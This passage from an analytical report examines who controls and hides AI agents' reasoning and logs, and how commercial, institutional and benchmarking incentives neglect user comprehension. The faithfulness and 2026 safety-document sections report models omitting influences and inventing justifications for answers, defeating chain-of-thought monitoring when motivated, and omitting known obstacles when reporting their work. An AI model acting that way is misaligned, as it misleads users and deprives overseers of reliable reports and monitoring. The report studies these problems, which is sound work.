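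Staufer and colleagues describe three of the agents at length, each the subject of strong public interest in its category. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is the clearest case of one company controlling nearly everything. OpenAI trains the model, builds the agent software and hosts the virtual computer on which the agent browses, so it can record the reasoning, the pages and the clicks, and decide what the user sees of each. The agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. It was also the only product in the Index that cryptographically signed its web requests, which lets a website confirm where a request came from. If residency went missing in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI could blame the aquarium's page or the teacher's wording, but not another software company.

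Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent. Perplexity has direct access to the browser where the agent acts, so it should be able to record the pages easily. Staufer and colleagues don't list it among the companies that run their own leading models, so it has less influence over how the agent's reasoning is written. But Perplexity still makes the main decision about what users see. Comet carries out a request without approval steps, and Staufer and colleagues found no easy way to intervene before it finishes. A company can therefore control the layer that matters most to users and still give them few ways to oversee the agent.

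HubSpot controls much less of what Breeze does. Breeze lets a business build agents for sales or customer service by filling in templates. The models come from OpenAI, and Breeze picks one automatically. HubSpot runs the software between the model and the customer, and the customer writes the instructions, chooses what triggers the agent and decides whether its actions need approval. Approval is on by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a record changes, can work in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product that neither side fully controls or can fully see, since HubSpot can't anticipate every use and the customer can't inspect the model.

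Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms generally leave it to the deploying business to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Many builder platforms also make safeguards optional modules for the customer to set up. Explaining what an agent did is a much bigger job than telling someone it is an AI, and if platforms leave that to the customer too, it will fall to the organisation that knows least about the model.

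In all three cases, the company has limited control over outside tools. The cases draw on the same public documents as the rest of the Index, so they are better evidence of who can record something than of what each company actually keeps.

### Who can make displayed reasoning faithful

An agent developer can show, shorten or hide the model's reasoning, but showing more of it won't make it faithful. The model generates that text, and the model's training largely determines how faithful it is.

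Models differ in how often they disclose what influenced their answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put a cue into exam questions and looked at the cases where it influenced the answer. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 described the cue's influence in 59% of those cases, while the same company's non-reasoning model did so in 7%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. An agent developer can use such results to pick a model that discloses these influences more often, but can't retrain somebody else's closed model.

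The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic, whose researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 in April 2025 on multiple-choice questions from two standard exams. They added six kinds of hints to the prompts, such as a suggested answer, a visual pattern, or information the model was not supposed to have. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and R1 in 39%. Young notes that reasoning that omitted the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so users shouldn't take length as a sign of candour.

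In a second experiment, the Anthropic researchers rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models came to rely on the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often made up a justification for the wrong answer, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a report in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. An invented reason is worse for users than no reason, because they may believe it.

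Researchers dispute how much the 25% and 39% figures prove. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without the model ever naming it. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful by other measures. In earlier work that Young cites, three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Quoting any single figure as a model's honesty score would therefore be a mistake.

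The objection is fair about what goes on in the model, but it doesn't help the teacher much. Reasoning that multiplies the residents' price by 50 is faithful in Zaman and Srivastava's sense, since the price list visibly shaped it, but the teacher still needs to see the word "resident" on the screen. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If agents behave similarly, they are most likely to leave out ordinary influences like a price list. This is a guess, because all of these tests used exam questions or puzzles rather than long tasks with tools.

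Agent developers can still lose information that the model has supplied if their product hides the reasoning and shows only the answer. Young's study used a keyword search and found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of their final answers. The method is crude, but the gap is large enough that such a product could discard most of these admissions.

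### What developers' safety documents said in 2026

The models in Anthropic's study are old now, but later safety documents don't suggest the problem has gone away. Developers still treat written reasoning as useful evidence, but they report that their newest models can work around it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI says that keeping the reasoning monitorable is still a core goal.

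According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's reports on that model similarly found that its reasoning is readable by default, but that it can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive, although doing so somewhat lowers its performance on hard tasks. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post about Anthropic's safety report, raises the related worry that monitoring misses any reasoning that never appears in the text.

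The final report to the user can also be incomplete. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done", according to the company's head of safety systems, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. The company released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". Its overview, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For instance, an agent that couldn't open the non-resident price page might return its estimate without mentioning the failure.

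The loss of visible reasoning results mostly from the model developer's choices, in which agent developers and deployers have no say. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI researchers compared the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and attributed the loss to architecture, training methods and savings on computing, as well as to growing ability. One such architecture is the looped Transformer, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work without producing text. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

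Even a government tester depends on the model developer for access. OpenAI temporarily asked the UK's AI Security Institute to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and the institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. In one of its simulations, a GPT-6.2 Astra monitor missed 19% of the runs in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning. Exame points out that OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of runs or explain the result, and that other tests have found reasoning helpful to monitors. A plausible explanation can presumably reassure people in the same way it reassures a model.

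### The aquarium booking, layer by layer

Suppose the teacher's school had deployed the ticket-buying agent. The school bought it from an agent developer that built it on another company's model. The table follows the booking in order and lists who could have revealed the residency assumption that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe.

| Point in the booking | Who controls it | What could have revealed the assumption | What could have kept it hidden |
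|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the agent | The school | A standing rule to check who qualifies for a discount; required approval for purchases | Nobody was thinking of aquarium tickets when choosing the settings |
| Opening the price list | The aquarium | Both prices side by side; a residency question at checkout | The non-resident price is on another page |
| Choosing a price | The model developer, through training | A question to the teacher, or a stated assumption in the reasoning and the answer | The model doesn't register a choice, or the developer withholds the reasoning |
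| Returning the estimate | The agent developer | The non-resident price beside the total, with a link to the page | The software logs the page and displays only the total |
| Buying the tickets | The agent developer, within the school's settings | A prompt that names the ticket type, such as "50 resident child tickets" | The prompt gives only the total, or the school has switched it off |

The school office probably has the pupils' addresses and the agent developer can see the price list, but neither has both. The model developer may handle the text of both the request and the page, but it doesn't control what appears on the screen. That left the teacher to compare the addresses with the price list. The best time to do this was at the estimate, when the agent had already read the page and nobody had paid yet.

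One party can fill several rows, and who fills each row depends on the product. In ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI would fill every row except the school's and the aquarium's. With a platform like Breeze, the school would do more of the work, including writing the agent's instructions and deciding whether a purchase needs approval.

Someone investigating the surcharge afterwards could follow the same order, starting with the agent software's log of what the aquarium's site returned. If the non-resident price isn't in the log, either the aquarium had made it hard to find or the agent stopped looking too soon. If the price is in the log and the model's reasoning but wasn't on the teacher's screen, the agent developer's display or the school's settings removed it. If the price is in the log but not in the reasoning, the model missed or ignored it, although the agent developer could still have added its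 own check. The investigator would need both the log and the reasoning, because the teacher's screen alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish these cases.

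## Commercial incentives that favour capability over understanding

The agent developer could have shown the non-resident price beside the total by adding one line of text. Whether a company spends money on that line depends largely on whether it helps sell the product. Several commercial pressures discourage companies from adding it, and companies have openly described some of these pressures when explaining why they removed information from their screens.

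### What buyers can compare before they pay

A school choosing between two agents can compare how well they work in a morning by giving both the same 20 booking requests, timing them and counting the correct results. Finding out whether teachers would understand what each agent did is much harder. The school would need runs that contain mistakes, questions with known answers and teachers who hadn't seen the runs before. Few buyers will go to that trouble, and the public documentation is too patchy to help much.

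Using the product may not reveal the problem either. Users notice every day that an agent is slow, but a display that leaves out an assumption looks just like one with no assumption to report. The teacher found out only because the aquarium asked for more money. Economists call a product or service a credence good when buyers can't judge its quality even after using it, as with a car repair. A comprehension interface is partly a credence good. In a large organisation, the person who signs the contract may also never see the interface.

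In a 1970 paper on used cars, George Akerlof explained what can happen when buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. Buyers offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers lower their offers again. An agent developer with an informative display is like the owner of a good car, because it can't charge more for quality that buyers don't see. The comparison is imperfect because Akerlof's sellers know how good their cars are, while a developer that has never tested its screens on users may not know how informative they are.

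Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 model of work with several tasks gives another reason why effort shifts away from comprehension. People paid for the part of a job that their employer can measure tend to neglect the rest. The standard example is a teacher paid according to test scores, who has less reason to encourage curiosity. A company whose sales depend on speed and task success has a similar reason to move its designers and engineers onto those. The effect is strongest when the tasks compete for the same time. It weakens when work on comprehension also improves task success, for example if a clear trace helps engineers find out why the agent fails.

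Both theories fit the market for agents, but applying them to it is an inference. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all explained the decisions described below. Google and Anthropic said most users didn't want the detail, and none of the three said buyers had failed to notice good displays.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent developer can afford to build one new feature, which it will sell as an optional extra. The developer could add a note to each result listing the assumptions that might change it. This would save each user $9 a month in mistakes, net of the time spent reading the notes. Or the developer could make the agent faster, which is worth $6 a month to each user. Both features cost the same to build. These figures are made up.

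Every buyer notices the extra speed during a free trial, so the developer can charge $6 and sell it to everyone. Only a third of buyers recognise what the note is worth, so charging $9 for it would bring in an average of $3 per user. The developer therefore builds the speed feature, although the note would have been worth $3 more to each user.

The note earns more once over two-thirds of buyers recognise its value, because $9 multiplied by that share then exceeds $6. A public test of which agents people understand could raise the share to 80%, which would reverse the choice.

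| Buyers who recognise the note's value | Earned per user from the note | Earned per user from speed | What the developer builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | $3.00 | $6.00 | Speed |
| Two thirds | $6.00 | $6.00 | Either |
| 80% | $7.20 | $6.00 | The note |

The result depends on selling the feature separately. Suppose instead that everyone pays one price for the whole product, and that the basic agent is worth $20 a month to each of them. With the speed feature, the developer can charge everyone $26. With the note, it can charge $29, but the fifth of buyers who still don't see the note's value will leave, so it earns an average of $23.20 per potential buyer. About 90% of buyers would have to recognise the note's value before it earned more than the speed feature. A public test may therefore have to reach nearly everyone to change what developers include in a product with a single price.

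When companies charge extra for features that help users understand an agent, people who don't recognise the value of those features go without them. They may be the people most likely to miss the agent's mistakes.

### Reasoning that rivals could copy: OpenAI, 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Users saw a model-written summary of the reasoning, but not the raw text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave three reasons for withholding it: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, such as manipulating the user.

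The monitoring argument has merit. Monitoring works best when the model writes its reasoning freely, so OpenAI didn't want to train the model to keep that text within its content policies. Without that training, the text might contain things OpenAI didn't want to show customers. A company that had to publish all of the reasoning would be tempted to train the model to make it presentable, which could make it less honest. But this argument supports hiding only the raw text, and a company that accepts it can still give users a detailed account of what the agent did and assumed. OpenAI acknowledged that its decision had disadvantages, and said it was teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its answers.

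Hiding a model's reasoning gives a company a competitive advantage by making the model harder to copy. In distillation, a company trains a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a more capable one, and visible reasoning gives the imitator the steps as well as the final answer. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, explained why this text is valuable to rivals. He also offered what he called a cynical explanation for hiding it, that OpenAI may have realised people would notice how incoherent the raw text was. He said DeepSeek's R1 produces 30 pages of "pseudo-English" for a simple planning problem.

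Rivals would want a model's reasoning even if it doesn't faithfully explain the answer, because it can still be good training material. Kambhampati points to experiments in which models trained on false reasoning and correct answers learned to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully prepared reasoning. R1's long traces fit the same pattern, since they are very useful for training but very hard for people to follow.

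A company can keep raw reasoning from its rivals with little harm to most users, as long as it gives those users something more readable. Fear of copying is a much weaker excuse for leaving "residents' price" off a receipt, since a rival would learn almost nothing from those words.

Preventing copying is the best-documented commercial motive, because OpenAI itself cited competitive advantage, though it didn't say how much weight it gave each reason. It still guards the full text closely, as it showed in 2026 when it placed temporary limits on the UK's AI Security Institute.

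### Detail that few people read: Google, 2025

OpenAI's decision to hide its models' raw reasoning gave competitors a way to distinguish their products. According to VentureBeat, visible reasoning was one of the main advantages of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro over OpenAI's o1 and o3. Google gave up that advantage around its developer conference in May 2025, when it replaced the raw reasoning in AI Studio, the site where developers try out its models, with summaries. Developers who built products on Google's programming interface gained information from the change, because Google had stopped supplying raw reasoning there some months earlier.

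Developers objected in *Massive Regression*, a long thread on Google's forum. They had used the raw text to find mistaken assumptions and improve their instructions, and one needed it to check that the model was following custom rules exactly. Another pointed out that customers could no longer verify the token counts on their bills (tokens are the units of text that AI companies charge for). VentureBeat quotes a developer who had used the reasoning to tune agents' workflows.

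Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, distinguished between Gemini app users and developers in his reply. He wrote that very few people read the reasoning in the app, so the app was a better product without it. He accepted the developers' case and said Google could explore restoring the raw text in AI Studio. He could imagine raw reasoning becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models do more work with tools. Google also conceded in the thread that its summaries weren't detailed enough for debugging, and promised developers early notice of future changes.

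According to *Gemini thinking*, Google's current guide for developers, Gemini's programming interface returns only the final output by default, but developers can switch on summaries of the model's reasoning. A developer building an agent on Gemini therefore has to request these summaries before showing users any account of that reasoning.

Google's comment about the app is good evidence that companies see review effort as a flaw in the product. The path maps described earlier did add more than two minutes to each review. Customers notice that delay immediately but may never learn of the mistake it prevented.

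Low readership is a poor measure of value, though. Few people read the itemised part of a phone bill until a charge looks wrong. People may also ignore reasoning because it is badly written, which is a reason to improve it. Google had a fair case for sparing app users pages of raw text, but those users are the least able to check an agent's work in other ways, so they need the summary to include the assumptions that matter.

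### Speed and screen space: Anthropic, 2026

Claude Code used to list each file as the agent read it, with the number of lines. According to Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, version 2.1.20 replaced the list with a single line giving only the number of files, and moved the details behind a keyboard shortcut. A blogger called Yoshi complained in a post titled "Claude Code is Being Dumbed Down", and the argument continued on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

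Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, explained the change there. At launch the agent could run for less than 30 seconds before going off course. By February 2026 it often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days, so it had far more actions to list. Claude Code runs mainly in a terminal, a text window with one font size and little room. Users had often told Anthropic that the output was overwhelming. Staff tried the shorter display for over a month before releasing it. Cherny said most users preferred it but admitted Anthropic had "missed the mark" for some.

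One of those users, the chief technology officer of a company, wanted to see which files the agent opened first, because a word like "payment" can turn up in unrelated parts of a large codebase. The check took a few seconds, and then they could safely move on to other work. Another user had often noticed that the agent was missing some context and interrupted it, saving thousands of tokens.

Blind or partially sighted users may be worse off still. One commenter, who runs technology at an accessibility company, uses a screen reader, which reads text aloud in order. Once the file names were removed, the commenter could hear either a bare count or a long run of detail that a sighted person would skim. The old list of names had been a usable middle ground. A display that most users prefer can still cause a loss like this, which is a good reason to test displays separately with the people who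 depend on them most.

Cherny responded by changing the existing verbose mode to show file paths without the rest of the detail. Several people still wanted a separate switch, and some found verbose mode's output too long. A third-party patch, *Show File in Collapsed Read*, restores the file names to the collapsed line. According to its description, Claude Code already extracted the names and showed them briefly while it worked, then discarded them when the line collapsed. If that is right, Anthropic saved screen space but very little computation by removing them.

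Anthropic also stopped displaying Claude's reasoning by default. Cherny later commented that most people didn't look at it, and that hiding it made Claude Code faster because the software no longer had to produce summaries. *Week 14* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for 30 March to 3 April, lists the summaries as off by default in interactive sessions, with a setting to restore them. This is the closest real case to the invented example, since Anthropic made the product faster by removing something that helped people follow the agent.

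Users disagreed about what they had lost. Some had relied on the reasoning text to notice instructions they had forgotten to give, or to stop the agent when it went in the wrong direction. One user had seen Claude write confused reasoning and then do the right thing, and another argued that the finished code was better evidence than the reasoning. The complaints continued into May, when customers at workshops in London raised the missing text and broader concerns about accountability, according to a summary of a Bloomberg report in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026).

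Several commenters suspected that Anthropic's real motive was to prevent copying. Cherny didn't mention copying in his explanation, but the company clearly worries about it. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* describes a covert check for users in China or connected to Chinese AI laboratories. A member of the Claude Code team called the check an experiment meant partly to "protect against distillation", and said that Anthropic was removing it. Concern about copying has therefore influenced at least one feature that Anthropic hid from Claude Code's users. It may also have influenced the decision to hide the reasoning, but outsiders can't tell from this evidence.

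The condensed style is still in use. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* for 18 September 2026 refers to a line reading "Ran N shell commands", and verbose mode remains a setting. Users can get much of the detail back if they know where to look. One Hacker News user had wondered why the file names had disappeared and suggested an on-screen message explaining how to restore them, which would have taken up one line for a few days.

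### Records that could count against the company

Detailed logs can be used as evidence against the company that keeps them. Suppose the school asks the agent developer to refund the aquarium surcharge. A log showing that the model had the non-resident price in its input would support the school's claim, and without one the school would have little evidence. The company's lawyers might well advise it to record less. This mechanism is an inference, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic didn't give it as a reason for their decisions, and a company that had acted on such advice would be unlikely to say so.

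One critic analysed stored Claude Code transcripts and concluded that the depth of Claude's thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February 2026. Cherny replied that hiding the model's reasoning had probably affected the analysis, because the stored transcripts no longer contained it. He also listed two changes to how much the model thinks, including a lower default effort level. The critic may have been right that something had changed, but the missing reasoning made it hard to say how much. The complaint about Google's token counts was similar, because customers had lost a way to check what they were paying for.

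Good records can also protect a company. If the log showed that the school had switched off approval for purchases, the agent developer would want to produce it. How much a company records will depend partly on how often it expects to be at fault and on which side has to prove fault.

### The labour illusion

Pu and colleagues cite research which found that visible signs of computation can raise people's opinion of the output regardless of its quality, an effect known as the labour illusion. A scrolling list of steps might therefore help to sell an agent even if nobody learns anything from it.

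In the invented example, an animated progress list that added $4 of perceived value for every buyer would earn more than the $9 note that only a third of them appreciated. The list could also do harm, because someone impressed by the activity may check the result less carefully.

A line such as "Read 3 files" shows that the agent is busy, but not whether it is looking in the right folder. One person on Hacker News asked Cherny what a user was supposed to do with the number of files, and whether it could ever show that the model was on the right track, which is a good question to ask about any progress display.

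Cherny's account contains no evidence that Anthropic chose the line to impress people, and he was trying to show less activity. Experiments support the psychological effect, but the idea that agent companies profit from it is an inference. A company could check its own product by showing some test users the real steps and others the steps from a different run. If both groups were equally satisfied, the display would be reassuring people without informing them.

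### Commercial reasons to help users understand

Some commercial incentives favour comprehension, and the best documented is developers' need to debug agents. Kilpatrick said that Google had left raw reasoning in AI Studio because developers needed it, and Anthropic reworked verbose mode after programmers complained. These customers lose time and money when they can't see why an agent failed. They can also switch to another model, which one commenter in the Claude Code discussion said takes only a few changed settings. That threat is weaker when competitors hide the same things, as Google did about eight months after OpenAI.

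Large organisations may want records for their auditors or their own clients. VentureBeat argues that hidden reasoning makes AI hard to trust where mistakes are expensive, and gives businesses a reason to consider open models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning they can read in full. The argument is plausible, but the article gives no sales figures to show that businesses have switched. Monks's advertising clients want to see its agents' prompts and reasoning, which is some direct evidence of demand. However, an audit requirement is more likely to produce complete logs, which an auditor can spend a week reading, than screens that a teacher buying tickets has time to read.

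Trust can be a selling point, especially for agents that handle money. An agent developer that could show its users give clear, informed approval would have a better case for regaining access to an American bank that had blocked outside agents. The developer would then benefit commercially from approval prompts that convinced the bank, which has the money and staff to test them properly. Consumers mostly have to rely on their impression of the product, which the labour illusion can improve much more cheaply.

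Usability gives developers another reason to build parts of a comprehension interface. Feng and colleagues point out that some of their six interface patterns already have commercial incentives behind them, because they make agents easier to use. Many developers showed their agents' reasoning without any rule requiring it, though few told users what state a sandbox was in. A regulator who ignored these incentives would waste effort on features that companies want to provide anyway.

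But Feng and colleagues also warned in 2025 that developers might remove these features for convenience, under market pressure, or after A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users and keeps the one that scores better. Within months, Anthropic had cut back both the actions and the reasoning that Claude Code shows by default. Anthropic described a trial among its own staff rather than an A/B test, but either method can mislead a company that measures only which version people prefer or how quickly they finish, because neither measure shows whether they still understand what the agent did. The company could find out by adding a few questions about the agent's work to the same trial.

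The programmers who objected to these changes knew what the product used to show, understood why a file name mattered and could argue directly with the person responsible. One of them could patch the software. A teacher whose booking agent stopped listing the pages it had read might never notice, and the company would probably take the lack of complaints as approval.

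## Institutional incentives in companies, research and public bodies

An organisation can neglect whether users understand its agents even when nobody there gains from the neglect. Suppose showing the non-resident price would not reduce the agent developer's sales or give its rivals anything to copy. The note could still be missing because the engineers thought the designers were handling it, and the designers had no accepted way to show that it helped. By the time a customer asked, the software might no longer have the page the agent had read. Researchers and public bodies have similar habits, which matter because companies pay attention to what benchmarks and indices measure.

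### Thirteen people at one company

Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at a large, unnamed technology company about transparency in systems where several AI agents work together. All 13 had built such a system, at least as a prototype. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer or data scientist, and five had roles such as product manager or designer.

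They meant different things by transparency. One wanted open code and a package to let outsiders reproduce the results. Two wanted users to know what a tool can't do, and one of these said companies rarely mention it. Others asked for a diagram of the messages between agents, a record a compliance team could check, or a measure of bias in the generated text. A team could meet any one of these requests and call its agent transparent, and the teacher planning the school trip might still not learn about residency.

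Several participants saw visibility first as a debugging aid. One thought it was too early to offer ordinary users much transparency, and that developers should see the inner workings first. In their discussion, Naik and colleagues attribute this view to three participants. But their findings show that one of the other two recommended high-level summaries for users, and the other asked for step-by-step logs that both developers and users could follow. Support for putting developers first is therefore weaker than Naik and colleagues suggest. Debugging is still a likely starting point. A debugging log would include the non-resident price, because engineers want to know what information the agent had, but they would have no reason to make the log flag that price for a teacher.

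The "catch-22" of the title comes from a single participant. Businesses need transparency before they can rely on agents in the long run, but while deciding whether to adopt one, they mostly want proof that it works. They therefore require transparency only after they depend on the product. Another participant said that developers tend to think about transparency when something goes wrong, and that "usually people don't care until it is relevant for them". That can be too late, because a company can redesign a screen in a few weeks but can't display information, such as a price, that its software never saved.

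A sample from one company can show that these views exist and that colleagues use the same word for different things, but not how common each view is. Even if Naik and colleagues had picked their 13 participants at random, a view held by one of them could be shared by anywhere from well under 1% to about 36% of the staff. But they recruited through internal developer communities, emails and referrals, and excluded senior executives, so the sample leaves out the people who set the company's priorities. The interviews also record what people thought about transparency, not what their products showed.

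### Who has the job

Product managers decide much of what a software team builds and when it ships, so engineers and ethics staff often regard them as the people who could stop a bad release. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles in several countries. The managers mostly saw themselves as upholding rules set by people above them. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team was handling responsible AI (work on fairness, privacy, transparency and similar concerns). "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one said. If the other teams assume the same, a product could be released without anyone having checked it for these concerns.

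In the survey, 77% of respondents said they or their team had trouble because it was unclear what responsibility looks like, and 37% mentioned a lack of incentives. One interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". A manager who delays a booking agent by two weeks so that teachers can try out its estimates has to explain the late launch without being able to show how much the delay prevented in surcharges.

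Smith and colleagues also examined which working conditions were associated with eight responsible-AI practices. Committed leadership, written principles and company policies were each associated with all eight. With committed leadership, the odds of each practice were between 1.94 and 4.42 times as high. If a quarter of managers would otherwise follow a practice, tripling the odds would raise the share to half. Clear incentives had no statistically significant link to data privacy or transparency work.

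Incentives may still matter for comprehension. The survey's example of transparency work was documenting datasets and models, which one person can do without a budget. Testing whether users understand an agent takes participants, money and several people's time, so it is more like an audit, and audit-like practices had the strongest link to incentives. All of these results are self-reported and come from one point in time, so they can't show that changing leadership or incentives would change what a team does.

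*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. The review is not specific to agents, but more than 120 of the studies reported that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners often have to fit their checks into deadlines and budgets that model or product teams set. Start-ups leave even less room for this work because they are trying to survive.

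The review also found a persistent shortage of design-focused and user-facing staff, whose positions are often insecure. Teams usually involve end users only after settling the core features, and mostly through researchers who speak for them. User testing at that stage can catch a confusing label, but the team will be reluctant to rebuild the underlying log.

In studies from before 2022, practitioners typically improvised their work on explaining models, without guidance or formal support. Studies since 2023 more often describe planned work with set requirements, internal audits and dedicated roles. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) similarly reports that early efforts depended on self-motivated advocates, while many practitioners now have a formal duty to consider these issues. Deadlines and unequal staffing remain problems, and some practitioners fear that the formal process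 will become box-ticking. For example, a message as uninformative as "Read 3 files" would satisfy a checklist that required only that an agent display its activity.

Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, while only two ran controlled experiments. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and may be quicker to call it neglected. Still, the complaint recurs over six years and across many companies, so it is unlikely to come only from a few disappointed advocates.

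### What agent benchmarks score

Researchers could supply the measure that design teams lack, but well-known agent benchmarks measure other things. SWE-bench Verified gives agents real software problems, and *EarlyEval* (2026) compares agents on it by their resolve rate, the share of problems they fix. The leaderboard in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers several benchmarks and lists each agent's accuracy and the cost of its run, with separate charts for the amount of text it generated. The leaderboard in *AstaBench* (2025), for agents that help with scientific research, records cost, how open each agent's code is and whether the agent used the standard tools.

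None of these figures depends on anyone understanding what the agent did. An agent with fully open code can still bury a scoring threshold in its log, as the agent in the Atlas example did. The Allen Institute for AI produced AstaBench and also helped to build Atlas, so people at an institute can be aware of the problem without that changing what its leaderboard reports.

Another, more basic reason benchmarks would miss the school's mistake is that a benchmark task normally has to include everything needed to mark the answer. If the answer key listed the residents' price, the agent would get full marks.

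Wider reviews find the same preference for technical measures. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, examined 84 papers on evaluating agents, published between January 2023 and April 2025. Technical measures such as accuracy and speed appeared in 83% of the papers and human-centred measures in 30%, while only 15% used both. The 30% overstates how often comprehension was measured, because it also includes trust, usability and how well an agent fits into people's work. Most human-centred measures were improvised, and only 18% used a validated instrument. Designers therefore have few accepted tests for proving that a new display helps. The review couldn't cover companies' private evaluations, some of which may be better.

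A related problem in explainable AI, the field that develops ways to make models' outputs understandable, is that few papers include studies with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith et al., 2025) identified 18,254 papers by keyword and found that 128 (0.7%) included some form of human study. A keyword search will miss some studies, but even ten times as many would be only 7%.

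Even research that starts with users may not test what they understand. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) describes end users as "the group most underserved by current transparency practice". Its survey covers which transparency features people consider important and which they think they already have. The results are useful for deciding what to build, but they don't measure comprehension.

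### What a benchmark run and a user study cost

Benchmarks are attractive partly because a team can run one overnight after each change to its agent, although each run costs money. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of about $800 in model fees to run one agent on its selection from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. *EarlyEval* reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and that one through SWE-bench Multimodal costs over $2,200 with the most expensive model it lists.

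Paying participants in a user study can cost about the same. Smith and colleagues based their survey payments on $16 an hour. At that rate, 48 people for an hour each would cost $768, although accountants or doctors would expect far more. The larger expense is staff time, because somebody has to prepare agent runs with known mistakes, write the questions, recruit people and mark the answers. If this took one researcher four weeks, or 160 hours, at an assumed $60 an hour, it would cost $9,600.

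| | Payments to participants | Staff time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | $768 | $9,600 | $10,368 |
| Repeat with the same runs and questions, needing two days of work | $768 | $960 | $1,728 |

On these assumptions, the first study costs about 13 times as much as the $800 benchmark run, and a repeat costs about twice as much. The comparison slightly understates the benchmark's cost, because the $800 leaves out the work of building it. Open-ended research takes longer. In Naik and colleagues' study, three researchers refined their analysis of nine hours of interviews over seven weeks, but a quiz with known answers needs much less interpretation.

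The gap between the two rows is the best argument for a shared collection of recorded runs and questions. Benchmarks became cheap to use because somebody built them once and let everyone else run them. Companies and researchers could use a shared collection to compare different displays of the same run. A company that changed the agent would still need some new runs, and every repeat of a study would need new participants.

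People who build AI systems make poor substitutes for users, although asking colleagues would be cheaper. Deng and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists put too much trust in charts they didn't fully understand and explained away the model's suspicious behaviour. People who know how an agent should behave may be especially good at filling in what its screen leaves out.

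Researchers sometimes object that small user studies give noisy results, but leaderboards are noisy too. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) looked at seven benchmarks and picked out the agents that offered the best accuracy for their cost. Moving from one of these agents to the next most expensive should improve accuracy, but in 27 of 35 such steps there wasn't enough evidence that it did.

### What transparency indices and safety institutes measure

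*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 indicators. University researchers produce the Index, and policymakers have drawn on it. The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024, although the indicators and the list of companies had both changed. The indicators all concern what a company discloses or does about matters such as training data, energy use, risk evaluations and usage policies, and none measures whether users understand this information.

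The closest indicator, "Intermediate tokens", measures whether end users can see the text that a model generates before its answer. A developer could satisfy it by showing pages of reasoning that nobody can follow, but apparently not by replacing that text with a short, accurate list of assumptions.

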